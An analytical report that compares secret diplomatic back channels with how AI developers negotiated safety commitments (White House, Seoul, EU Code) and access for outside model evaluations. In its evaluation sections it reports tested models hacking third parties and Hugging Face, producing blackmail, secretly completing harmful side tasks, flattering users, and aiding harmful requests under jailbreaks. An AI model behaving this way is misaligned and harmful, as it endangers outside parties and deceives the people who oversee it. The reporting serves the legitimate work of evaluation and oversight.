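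Secret talks cause problems once the agreement is public. Leaders haven't prepared their supporters for the concessions, and the groups they left out can organise against them. Leaders then lose the trust of either those groups, by carrying out the deal, or the other side, by failing to. If they respond by negotiating the next step in secret too, the opposition grows. Wanis-St. John therefore recommends using secrecy early and gradually reducing it, while building public support and carrying out the deal quickly. Pruitt (2008) similarly warned that heavy use of back channels can produce flimsy agreements that have too narrow a base or avoid major issues, unless the parties take time to assemble a broad coalition. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting*, were more positive, calling back channels a critical means for enemies to find cooperative solutions.

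### Oslo and Washington, 1993

Formal talks between Israel and the Palestinians began in Washington in December 1991 and went through ten rounds without an agreement (Sanders, *Honest brokers?*). The terms excluded the PLO, so Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza represented the Palestinian side. On 20 January 1993, two Israeli academics secretly met three PLO officials in a small Norwegian town. The Norwegian hosts booked the hotels, paid the bills and at first stayed out of the room (Waage, 2005, *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*). The ground rules were total secrecy, the right to withdraw any proposal, and no dwelling on past grievances.

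Both sets of talks aimed at interim self-government for the Palestinians and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later. The group in Norway had a joint draft by March. In May, after the Palestinians threatened to leave, Israel sent a senior diplomat, Uri Savir, to lead its side. An Israeli lawyer then rewrote the draft and removed several earlier concessions, including binding arbitration of disputes. The PLO answered in July with 26 demands, and the talks almost collapsed. To save them, Savir offered mutual recognition if the PLO accepted Israel's text. The two sides settled the last points on 18 August in eight hours of telephone calls, initialled the agreement two days later, and signed it in Washington on 13 September.

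The Norway and Washington talks differed in more than secrecy. The PLO took part directly in Norway, and its chairman, Yasir Arafat, could make whatever concessions he chose. An open session that included the PLO might also have done better than the Washington talks, though Israel would have found it much harder to agree to one.

American officials had sponsored the Washington talks and knew of the Oslo channel, but news of the agreement in August stunned them, Sanders writes. According to Waage, Norway had deliberately misled them since May because Israel threatened to end the Oslo talks if Norway told the Americans any more. JTA's *2 Sides Struck Deal on Their Own* reports that Hanan Ashrawi, a Palestinian spokeswoman, conceded that "the reality has superseded the negotiations in Washington".

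The opposition that Wanis-St. John describes soon followed. Israel's leaders had kept the army out of the Oslo talks, and a Palestinian negotiator told Wanis-St. John that the army took a harder line in the next round, on withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. Hamas, an Islamist group that rejected the peace process, carried out suicide attacks, and Israeli settlers increased their violence against Palestinians. In November 1995 an Israeli opponent of the process killed the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. The Israeli government elected in 1996 spent its term suspending and renegotiating troop withdrawals that its predecessor had agreed to. The negotiators had used secret back channels for five of the six agreements they reached between 1993 and 1995.

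These events fit Wanis-St. John's argument, but he developed it from them, so they aren't an independent test of it. Waage instead explains them by how much stronger Israel was than the PLO. Norway moved from hosting the talks to mediating them, and pressed mainly the PLO to give way because it knew that Israel would otherwise walk out. The resulting accord postponed the hardest issues and left much to Israel's judgement of how well the Palestinians were performing. Such an agreement might have failed even if the parties had negotiated it in public. A facilitator who has no power and works between a large developer and a small one could face similar pressure to favour the large one.

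### Oman and Geneva, 2013

The American talks with Iran in 2013 are a better test of Wanis-St. John's argument, because it predates them by seven years. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany were negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. According to the Associated Press' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013), these formal talks were making little progress at a February meeting in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The Iranians did not want to meet the Americans alone on the sidelines because they feared the public would find out.

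Oman provided another place to meet. Its ruler, Sultan Qaboos, had helped free American hikers held in Iran and then offered to mediate. Mid-level officials held preparatory meetings in 2011 and 2012, according to Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015). In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to the vice president, met Iranian officials in Oman. Two members of the American team had flown there directly from Almaty, Al-Monitor reported. The Americans wanted only to find out whether the two countries could arrange bilateral talks.

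Progress came after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani as president in June. Burns recalled in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016) that the earlier Iranian negotiators had authority only to explore. Al-Monitor (2015) quoted the foreign minister of the time as saying that Rouhani learned of the channel only after his election. Four more secret meetings followed between August and October. Three senior American officials told the Associated Press anonymously that these meetings produced much of the final agreement. The officials had an obvious interest in the channel's success, so they may have overstated how much it contributed.

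The other five powers heard about the talks only after Barack Obama and Rouhani spoke by telephone in late September. Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 30 September, and American officials then briefed their negotiating partners. At a round of the formal talks in Geneva in early November, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly questioned the draft, and the round ended without a deal. It looked to a former French ambassador to Iran as if Fabius had first seen the text when he arrived, according to Watching America's *How France and the United States Have Torn Each Other Apart*.

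Reports differ on who was to blame. The Nation's *French Sabotage on Iran*, an opinion piece, said France had forced a rewrite of an American draft. Breaking Defense's *Iranians Balked At Geneva Nuke Talks West Stood United* (2013) reported that the six powers had agreed on a text and Iran had rejected it. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, confirmed this. Both accounts could be true if Iran rejected the version France had helped rewrite. The Associated Press suggested that the secrecy may explain some of the tension with France, but France might have raised the same objections even if it had known from the start.

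About two weeks later, on 24 November, Iran and all six powers reached an interim agreement. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and other nuclear work in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Israel, which had no seat at the talks, denounced the agreement. Emery (2013) thought the back channel had made the deal possible, but also saw a growing rift between the United States and its traditional allies, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

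Burns said that both sides kept to the first agreement and that this laid the foundation for a comprehensive agreement with all six powers in July 2015. Secrecy had given way to formal talks early on, much as Wanis-St. John recommends. The United States withdrew from the comprehensive agreement in 2018, as Burns (2020) noted in *The Death of a Temperate Leader in an Intemperate Region*. The withdrawal came five years after the secret meetings and under a different president, so the way the talks began is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

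Events also helped the secret channel, which was useful because both governments had reasons to want a deal. Burns said that by early 2013 Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had both fallen by half, and Rouhani had promised voters relief from sanctions.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

Climate conferences rely on small private meetings, much like the WTO's Green Room. In *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) compared the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, which broke down, with the 2010 conference in Cancún, which reached an agreement. He drew on 55 interviews with negotiators, organisers, UN officials and observers. The main countries' power and interests had barely changed in a year, so he attributed much of the difference to how the hosts ran the talks.

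At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, the Danish hosts privately prepared a compromise text, but it leaked in the first week. Near the end, 30 leaders negotiated the final deal without 90 other heads of state and government. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of it in an even smaller meeting. The full conference, which needed consensus to adopt the deal, saw it at the last minute. Many of the excluded countries objected to how the group had produced it, and the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

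The Mexican hosts in Cancún also used small groups, but they let any country join. They consulted widely throughout the year and repeatedly said there was "no Mexican text". Mexico's foreign minister, who presided, released a compromise on the last day and received a standing ovation. Only Bolivia rejected the final package, and the minister declared a consensus over its objection.

All of Monheim's interviewees said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, and 97 per cent found it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 per cent called the process transparent and 87 per cent called it inclusive. Hindsight may have influenced these judgements, because the interviewees knew how each conference had ended. Denmark also had problems unrelated to secrecy. Its climate ministry and prime minister's office were rivals. The prime minister, who took over as chair, told delegates in the final hours that he did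 not know "your rules".

At the private meeting in Copenhagen, five countries with very different interests found a compromise on the central issues, and negotiators in Cancún built on it a year later. The failure in Copenhagen also made countries afraid that the whole UN process would collapse. Cancún may therefore have succeeded partly because of the private bargain that the excluded countries had refused to endorse.

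Monheim's doctoral thesis, *The 'power of process'* (2013), extends the comparison to trade and to biosafety, where talks on genetically modified organisms collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1999 and succeeded in Montreal in 2000. The biosafety talks may have succeeded because delegates were better prepared, not because the chairing was better. According to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), delegates had not resolved a single basic issue before they arrived in Cartagena. Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's later book noted a similar pattern in other climate conferences, including a failure in The Hague in 2000 and a well-run meeting in Lima in 2014. But it criticised him for not asking why the much-praised chairs of the rescued biosafety and climate talks were both Latin American. With so few conferences, it is hard to tell whether an open process or the chair's talent led to success.

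### Failed channels that stay secret

The record of secret diplomacy leaves out many failures too. Suppose that governments open 100 back channels, and 30 lead to agreements that become public because the parties have to carry them out. If only one in ten of the 70 failures comes to light, historians will know of 37 channels and find that 81 per cent of them succeeded, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Formal talks don't look more successful than they are in this way, because their failures are public, as the ten fruitless rounds in Washington were.

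Oslo was one of several back channels between Israel and the PLO, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and the others are much less famous. The Oman channel might never have become public if the talks had ended after the March 2013 meeting. The Associated Press received a tip about that meeting soon after it happened, but American officials disputed parts of the account and the agency could not confirm it. Obama did not tell Netanyahu about the meeting either, because the White House had promised to tell allies only about talks with substance.

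Another secret channel produced a text that neither side used. Between September 1994 and October 1995, a group led by Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister, and Mahmoud Abbas of the PLO met in Stockholm and drafted a framework for the issues postponed at Oslo. Wanis-St. John writes that after Rabin's assassination, neither side thought it feasible to reveal the draft. Historians know about the draft partly because Beilin later described it in a book.

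Even successful secret channels leave few records. Waage had full access to the Norwegian foreign ministry's files but found no minutes, memos or letters from the Oslo negotiations. Historians therefore rely heavily on memoirs, in which, Wanis-St. John notes, participants tend to assign blame and claim credit.

Even a complete record would not allow a fair comparison between secret and formal talks, because leaders choose when to open a back channel. Back channels will look more effective than they are if leaders open them when they are already willing to make concessions, and less effective than they are if leaders open them only when a dispute seems hopeless.

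### What carries over to companies

Wanis-St. John, who also worked as a mediator, saw back channels emerge in disputes between unions and employers and inside corporations, for many of the same reasons as in diplomacy. During the New York City transit strike of December 2005, back channels let both sides resume talks in private while they attacked each other at news conferences. AI developers are also rivals who hide their negotiating limits from each other, and their leaders have critics on their own side. A chief executive who has called a competitor reckless may find it easier to approach the competitor in private.

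The staff who carry out a safety agreement would be in much the same position as the Israeli army after Oslo. If a chief executive agrees to a testing period without consulting the engineers who run the tests, they may resist it or find it unworkable. Consulting a few of them early makes a leak more likely but reduces this risk.

The danger from excluded parties depends on what they can do when they find out. In Copenhagen, the excluded countries could block consensus on the deal as soon as they saw it. France, whose support the Americans needed, had time to object before the text was final. The groups that opposed the Oslo agreement had no vote, so they fought it after it was signed. A developer left out of a private deal on release dates would be more like those groups. It could not veto the deal, but it could launch a model early and make the participants regret waiting.

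Unlike the diplomats, AI developers must comply with competition law. This is a major difference, and hiding the talks could make a competition authority more suspicious of them.

Companies also have less time than governments. The Oslo talks took almost eight months from the first meeting to the signing, and the Oman channel took about eight months from March 2013 to the interim deal, after preparatory contacts that began in 2011. If developers negotiate about a particular model, it could be out of date before they reach an agreement. They would do better to negotiate rules for all future models, or to keep a channel open for use at short notice.

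Developers also can't make treaties, which are meant to bind a country even after its government changes. But formal agreements gave limited protection in these cases, since a new Israeli government renegotiated its predecessor's promises and a new American president left the Iran deal. A developer's next chief executive could do the same, and outsiders might have less warning because there would be no election beforehand. Companies may find it easier than governments to follow Wanis-St. John's advice to act quickly, since a developer could give a rival's testers access to a model within days of an agreement, while an army can need months to withdraw from a territory.

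## Safety commitments negotiated from 2023 to 2025

AI developers accepted three broad safety texts between 2023 and 2025: the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. Public authorities convened the talks on all three, so the companies dealt with officials as well as each other. The EU Code has by far the fullest public record.

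### The White House commitments

Some of the early talks were private. In late April 2023, executives from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft met Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, during a security conference in San Francisco. She urged them to consider watermarking, which makes AI-generated content identifiable, according to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, which relied on an unnamed official. The official also wanted companies to share what they learned about safety instead of competing on it. Both ideas appeared in the commitments three months later, but others were also proposing watermarking at the time, so that idea may not have come from this meeting.

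On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google together. The White House (2023) reported that they discussed transparency, testing of AI systems and protection against attacks, and that the executives promised only to keep talking to the administration. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, an article based on interviews with Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, adds that officials told the executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to.

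The White House therefore seems to have held the draft, much as a facilitator holds a single negotiating text. It isn't clear whether Reed's office showed drafts to the companies one at a time or together, or which company asked for what. The companies' statements don't settle this. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes a process "coordinated by the White House". Meta's Nick Clegg called it "White House-led", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, which also reported that the administration had consulted other governments, including Brazil's and India's.

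Former president Barack Obama may have provided another private channel. Aides told NBC News that he helped lay the groundwork for companies to agree to testing before release, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported that he met AI industry leaders, but in connection with Biden's later executive order. It is unclear from the reports whether he met the companies separately and passed on what he heard, which would have been part of a facilitator's job.

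On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a model. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no metrics for judging whether the companies kept these promises, and the White House could not give a timeline for outside checks. Some critics called the commitments toothless. According to the article on Reed, officials answered that this was what they could achieve in a month, although eleven weeks passed between the May meeting and the announcement.

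Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that an important clause changed between the first two rounds. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, but in September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could have kept releasing better models without ever being bound. The White House probably made the change because several of the new signatories were not at the frontier.

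The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Donald Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place, according to Wang and colleagues. Newer voluntary arrangements now exist alongside them, including the White House accord of September 2026. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government. He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the text, Fortune (2026) reported.

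### The Seoul commitments

Companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia joined American ones in signing the Seoul text. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed Mistral AI, G42, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu among them. The text left open the difficult question of risk thresholds, which the next summit, in France, was supposed to settle. This probably made it easier for sixteen very different companies to agree, because a company can more readily accept a duty to set a limit when it doesn't yet know how strict a limit the others will expect.

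It is less clear who wrote the text of the Seoul commitments. AGORA summarises it as an announcement on behalf of the UK and South Korean governments, but classifies it as proposed by a private-sector company. The summary had not yet been reviewed by a second editor, so the classification may be unreliable. Neither description shows whether the governments consulted the companies separately or together, so the commitments are poor evidence for or against either format.

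Four of the developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had still not given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported.

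More organisations had joined the UK government's published list by February 2025. Each company writes its own safety framework and may revise it, so what the Seoul commitments require in practice in 2026 depends largely on the current frameworks.

### How the EU drafted its Code

The EU Code is backed by a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models ("providers"). Article 56 of the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, described the Code as one of the Act's most important enforcement mechanisms. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act.

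The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to providers and to outsiders, including copyright holders' organisations. Thirteen independent experts served as chairs and vice-chairs and wrote the drafts of the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) described the AI Office's plan for four drafting rounds and a final version by April 2025. Each working group would meet three times, and participants could comment in writing within two weeks of a meeting. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, three months late and more than nine months after the opening session.

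The AI Office scheduled the first separate workshop for providers for 23 October 2024, before the chairs had released a draft. The chairs led the discussions and could base their questions on what providers had written in the consultation. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the full session. Other participants therefore knew about the workshops and could learn roughly what they covered, but not which company had asked for what.

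The chairs refined the commitments and added provisions in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and reported further "substantial changes" in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Each time, they invited feedback through an EU survey, the provider workshops and the working groups. If a duty became weaker after a workshop, the workshop was not necessarily the cause, because providers could also have requested the change in the survey or a working group.

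Companies and politicians also pressed for changes outside the formal process. In early 2025 Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code, Euronews (2025) reported. Members of the European Parliament pushed the other way. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said that he and other members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. His is one of the few claims that link changes in the Code to particular people. He credited political pressure rather than the full sessions or the workshops, though politicians have a reason to claim such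 credit.

One of the Code's working groups dealt with transparency and copyright together, while the other three covered the assessment of severe risks, technical safeguards and governance. The final Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Different experts wrote each chapter, which may fully explain the split, but the split also allowed a company to sign one chapter and refuse the others.

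### The dispute over provider-only workshops

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued that technology companies had used "structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice to weaken the rules for advanced models. The groups relied on interviews and an analysis of lobbying papers, Euronews reported. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text as the drafting neared its end. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups complained about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, in June 2025.

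The Commission's published reason for the workshops was that providers are the Code's main addressees, but the people a rule is meant to protect also have a stake in it. A stronger reason is that only providers know details such as how long a safety test takes on their newest models or how many engineers it needs. A chair who never hears this may write a duty that nobody can meet, or miss a stricter one that would take little extra work.

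But providers also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a test takes three weeks, and a provider that dislikes it tells the chairs it takes six. The other participants in a full session may suspect the figure is wrong but lack the data to show it. A rival provider has the data, and may be willing to correct the figure if it already runs the test cheaply and a strict rule would cost its competitors more. But if all the providers dislike the test, they have no reason to correct each other, and in a joint workshop each hears the others' estimates before giving its own. Chairs who want to detect a shared exaggeration would do better to question the providers separately first and compare their answers.

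This argument supports private questioning, and in some cases even the bilateral meetings that critics disliked, but not showing the latest text only to providers. The chairs can learn what a test costs without hiding the resulting clause from everyone else, and outside engineers or academics can dispute a cost estimate only if they know it has affected the draft. The chairs could publish the claims that led them to change a clause, without naming the companies, and give other participants time to reply. The AI Office's high-level minutes were a step toward this, but outsiders can't check a number from a summary of topics.

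It is harder to establish whether the companies' access weakened the final Code. Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions", which supports the campaigners' view of the outcome. But the Commission needed providers to sign, and they might have demanded the same concessions in a full session, where they could also have threatened not to sign.

### Who signed the Code

In late July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Meta refused, according to an update on the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Cohere and IBM. Meta and Zhipu were not among them. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety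 and security.

Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, but it refused the text that a regulator would use to judge its compliance with a law. This suggests that the voluntary pledges a company signs are a poor guide to what it will accept when a breach has legal consequences. Meta may also simply have objected to the text's contents, as its confidential paper suggests.

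A holdout gains less from refusing the Code than from refusing a purely voluntary pledge, because the Act still applies to it. Signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Meta has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, as does xAI on transparency and copyright. The other providers therefore know that Meta has similar duties even without its signature, although they may worry that it will find a cheaper way to meet them.

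### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed evidence on whether companies kept their promises, but only for the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They then searched documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met these indicators. They did not count leaks or press reports.

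The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must therefore have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

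A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The scores therefore show how much outsiders can verify better than they show what the companies did. Low scores still reveal a weakness in how the commitments were written, since the public can't hold a company to a promise that only the company can check.

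The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. Regular contact among them may have helped, but three of the indicators concern sharing information with other companies or through a forum, so membership itself could raise a company's score. The six were also among the first seven signatories, and most are very large companies with plenty of staff to write public reports. The study can't separate these explanations.

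The table below compares the texts on the four tests of progress. The score for Seoul comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the quality of twelve developers' safety policies, so it is not comparable with the 53 per cent for the White House commitments.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later more | 21 in full and 1 in part by September 2026 |
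| Specificity | Low: no metrics or timetable for checks | Mixed: a deadline for publishing frameworks, but each company sets its own thresholds | Higher: a standard documentation form and described practices |
| Coverage | Most large American developers, but not xAI or any Chinese developer | Broadest, including Meta, xAI and Zhipu | Most large American developers, but not Meta, and xAI only in part |
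| Delivery | Average score of 53% on public evidence | Median framework score of about 18% | The AI Office oversees compliance with the Act |

The Code is the most specific of these texts. It also avoids a problem that Wang and colleagues identified in the White House text, which gave the same duties to companies with very different businesses. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its long public drafting process probably helped, since hundreds of participants could point out vague wording. But the chairs also had a law to interpret and over nine months to do it, while Reed's office had neither, so the format alone doesn't explain the difference.

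Better wording will not ensure that companies keep their commitments. Benifei said that the credibility of Europe's rules now depends on whether the AI Office provides robust oversight and real consequences for companies that don't comply. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. For voluntary texts without a regulator, Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done to meet each commitment. Such reports would be most useful if they also covered what the company was doing before it signed, because a company can score well by promising to continue its existing practice.

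## Negotiating access for evaluations

A company's report on its own safety promises is easier to believe if outsiders have tested its models. Rivals, government institutes and independent organisations have run such tests, usually under a separate and mostly private agreement with each developer.

### The terms of access

An access agreement has to settle at least eight terms:

| Term | What the parties have to decide |
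|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the tester gets a public model or one still in development |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals the developer switches off |
| Depth | Whether the tester can only send queries or can also read the model's reasoning, see training records and question staff |
| Security | Who may use the access, where the tests run and whether the model can reach the internet |
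| Time | When access begins and ends, and whether the tester can extend it |
| Ownership of findings | Who may use the results, and for what |
| Right of reply | How long the developer has to comment before publication |
| Publication | What the tester may publish, and who decides on redactions |

A gap in the security term can harm people outside the agreement. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had turned off the filters that block hacking requests, given the models internet access, and not told them to stay offline.

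Time matters most when the tester doesn't know what it will find. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

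Most of these terms depend on who the two parties are. A developer risks little by letting a non-profit read its model's reasoning, but a rival could use the same text to improve a competing product. The depth of access a tester needs depends on what it wants to find out and whether its software works with the developer's model. Two rivals must also decide whether each gets as much access as it gives, which is hard to judge when their models differ. The right of reply varies less, because any developer wants a chance to correct mistakes.

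### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The best-documented access deal between frontier developers is the one OpenAI and Anthropic made in early summer 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

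The companies limited the exchange to models already publicly available through an API, an interface that lets outside software query a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also relaxed some safety filters that run outside its models and would have blocked the tests.

Access does not seem to have been equal. OpenAI's report quotes long passages of Opus 4's reasoning, whereas Bowman and colleagues could not use any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their tools did not work well with its interface. The two companies may have offered each other similar terms but learned different amounts.

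In Anthropic's main tests, a version of Claude played the user in about 1,250 long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. The o3 model was about as cautious as Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 were somewhat sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

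In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 produced it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had modified the scenario for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with those of other models. The Claude models were much more successful than OpenAI's at secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside a harmless one, a result unflattering to Anthropic. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between steps.

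OpenAI tested whether models follow instructions in the right order of priority and resist jailbreaks, and whether they invent facts or scheme. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more wrong answers, but o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to questions about real people.

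The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini on a large set of jailbreaks. After checking many of the answers by hand, OpenAI's researchers concluded that automatic grading errors caused most of the gap. OpenAI also tried to provoke deception with 13 scenarios, running each 100 times, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Both reports warn against exact comparisons, mainly because each company used tests designed around its own models. In Anthropic's setup, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. OpenAI had developed nearly all its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This gave each a chance to catch such problems and perhaps to ask for gentler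 wording, though neither report says what changed.

Little is known about how the companies negotiated the deal. Bowman and colleagues thanked three people at OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, for "facilitating this evaluation exercise". Hobbhahn may have helped to bring the companies together, or he may only have given technical help. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on the deception scenarios, so OpenAI, at least, already knew him.

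OpenAI and Anthropic published their safety evaluations of each other's models despite a commercial dispute. In August 2025, before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The ban applied to a different team from the one that ran the safety tests, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the events were unrelated, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported. But the tests were already over, so the ban could not have interrupted them. Rivals that want continuous access should agree beforehand whether a dispute elsewhere in the business can suspend it.

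It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated the exercise, and no known deal extends it to a third developer. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. Musk's proposal for such tests in 2026 also suggests they had not become normal practice.

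A developer can test a rival's public models without negotiating access. Anthropic described a study in which participants in its fellowship programme led work with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The researchers used more than 300,000 scenarios to compare how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI choose between conflicting principles. But a tester who wants an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, has to negotiate.

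### Agreements with government institutes

Developers have given governments more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST also said that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers may trust a government institute with more access because it doesn't sell a competing model.

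These agreements are easy to revise. CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson called them "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed all five major American laboratories as participants, but its five do not include Meta.

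The UK's institute had to wait for the access promised at Bletchley Park, but by 2026 it was testing both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with some safeguards turned off. In May 2026 Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute similar to the American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

Outsiders have since found it harder to learn what the American tests involve. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials later declined to produce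 key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

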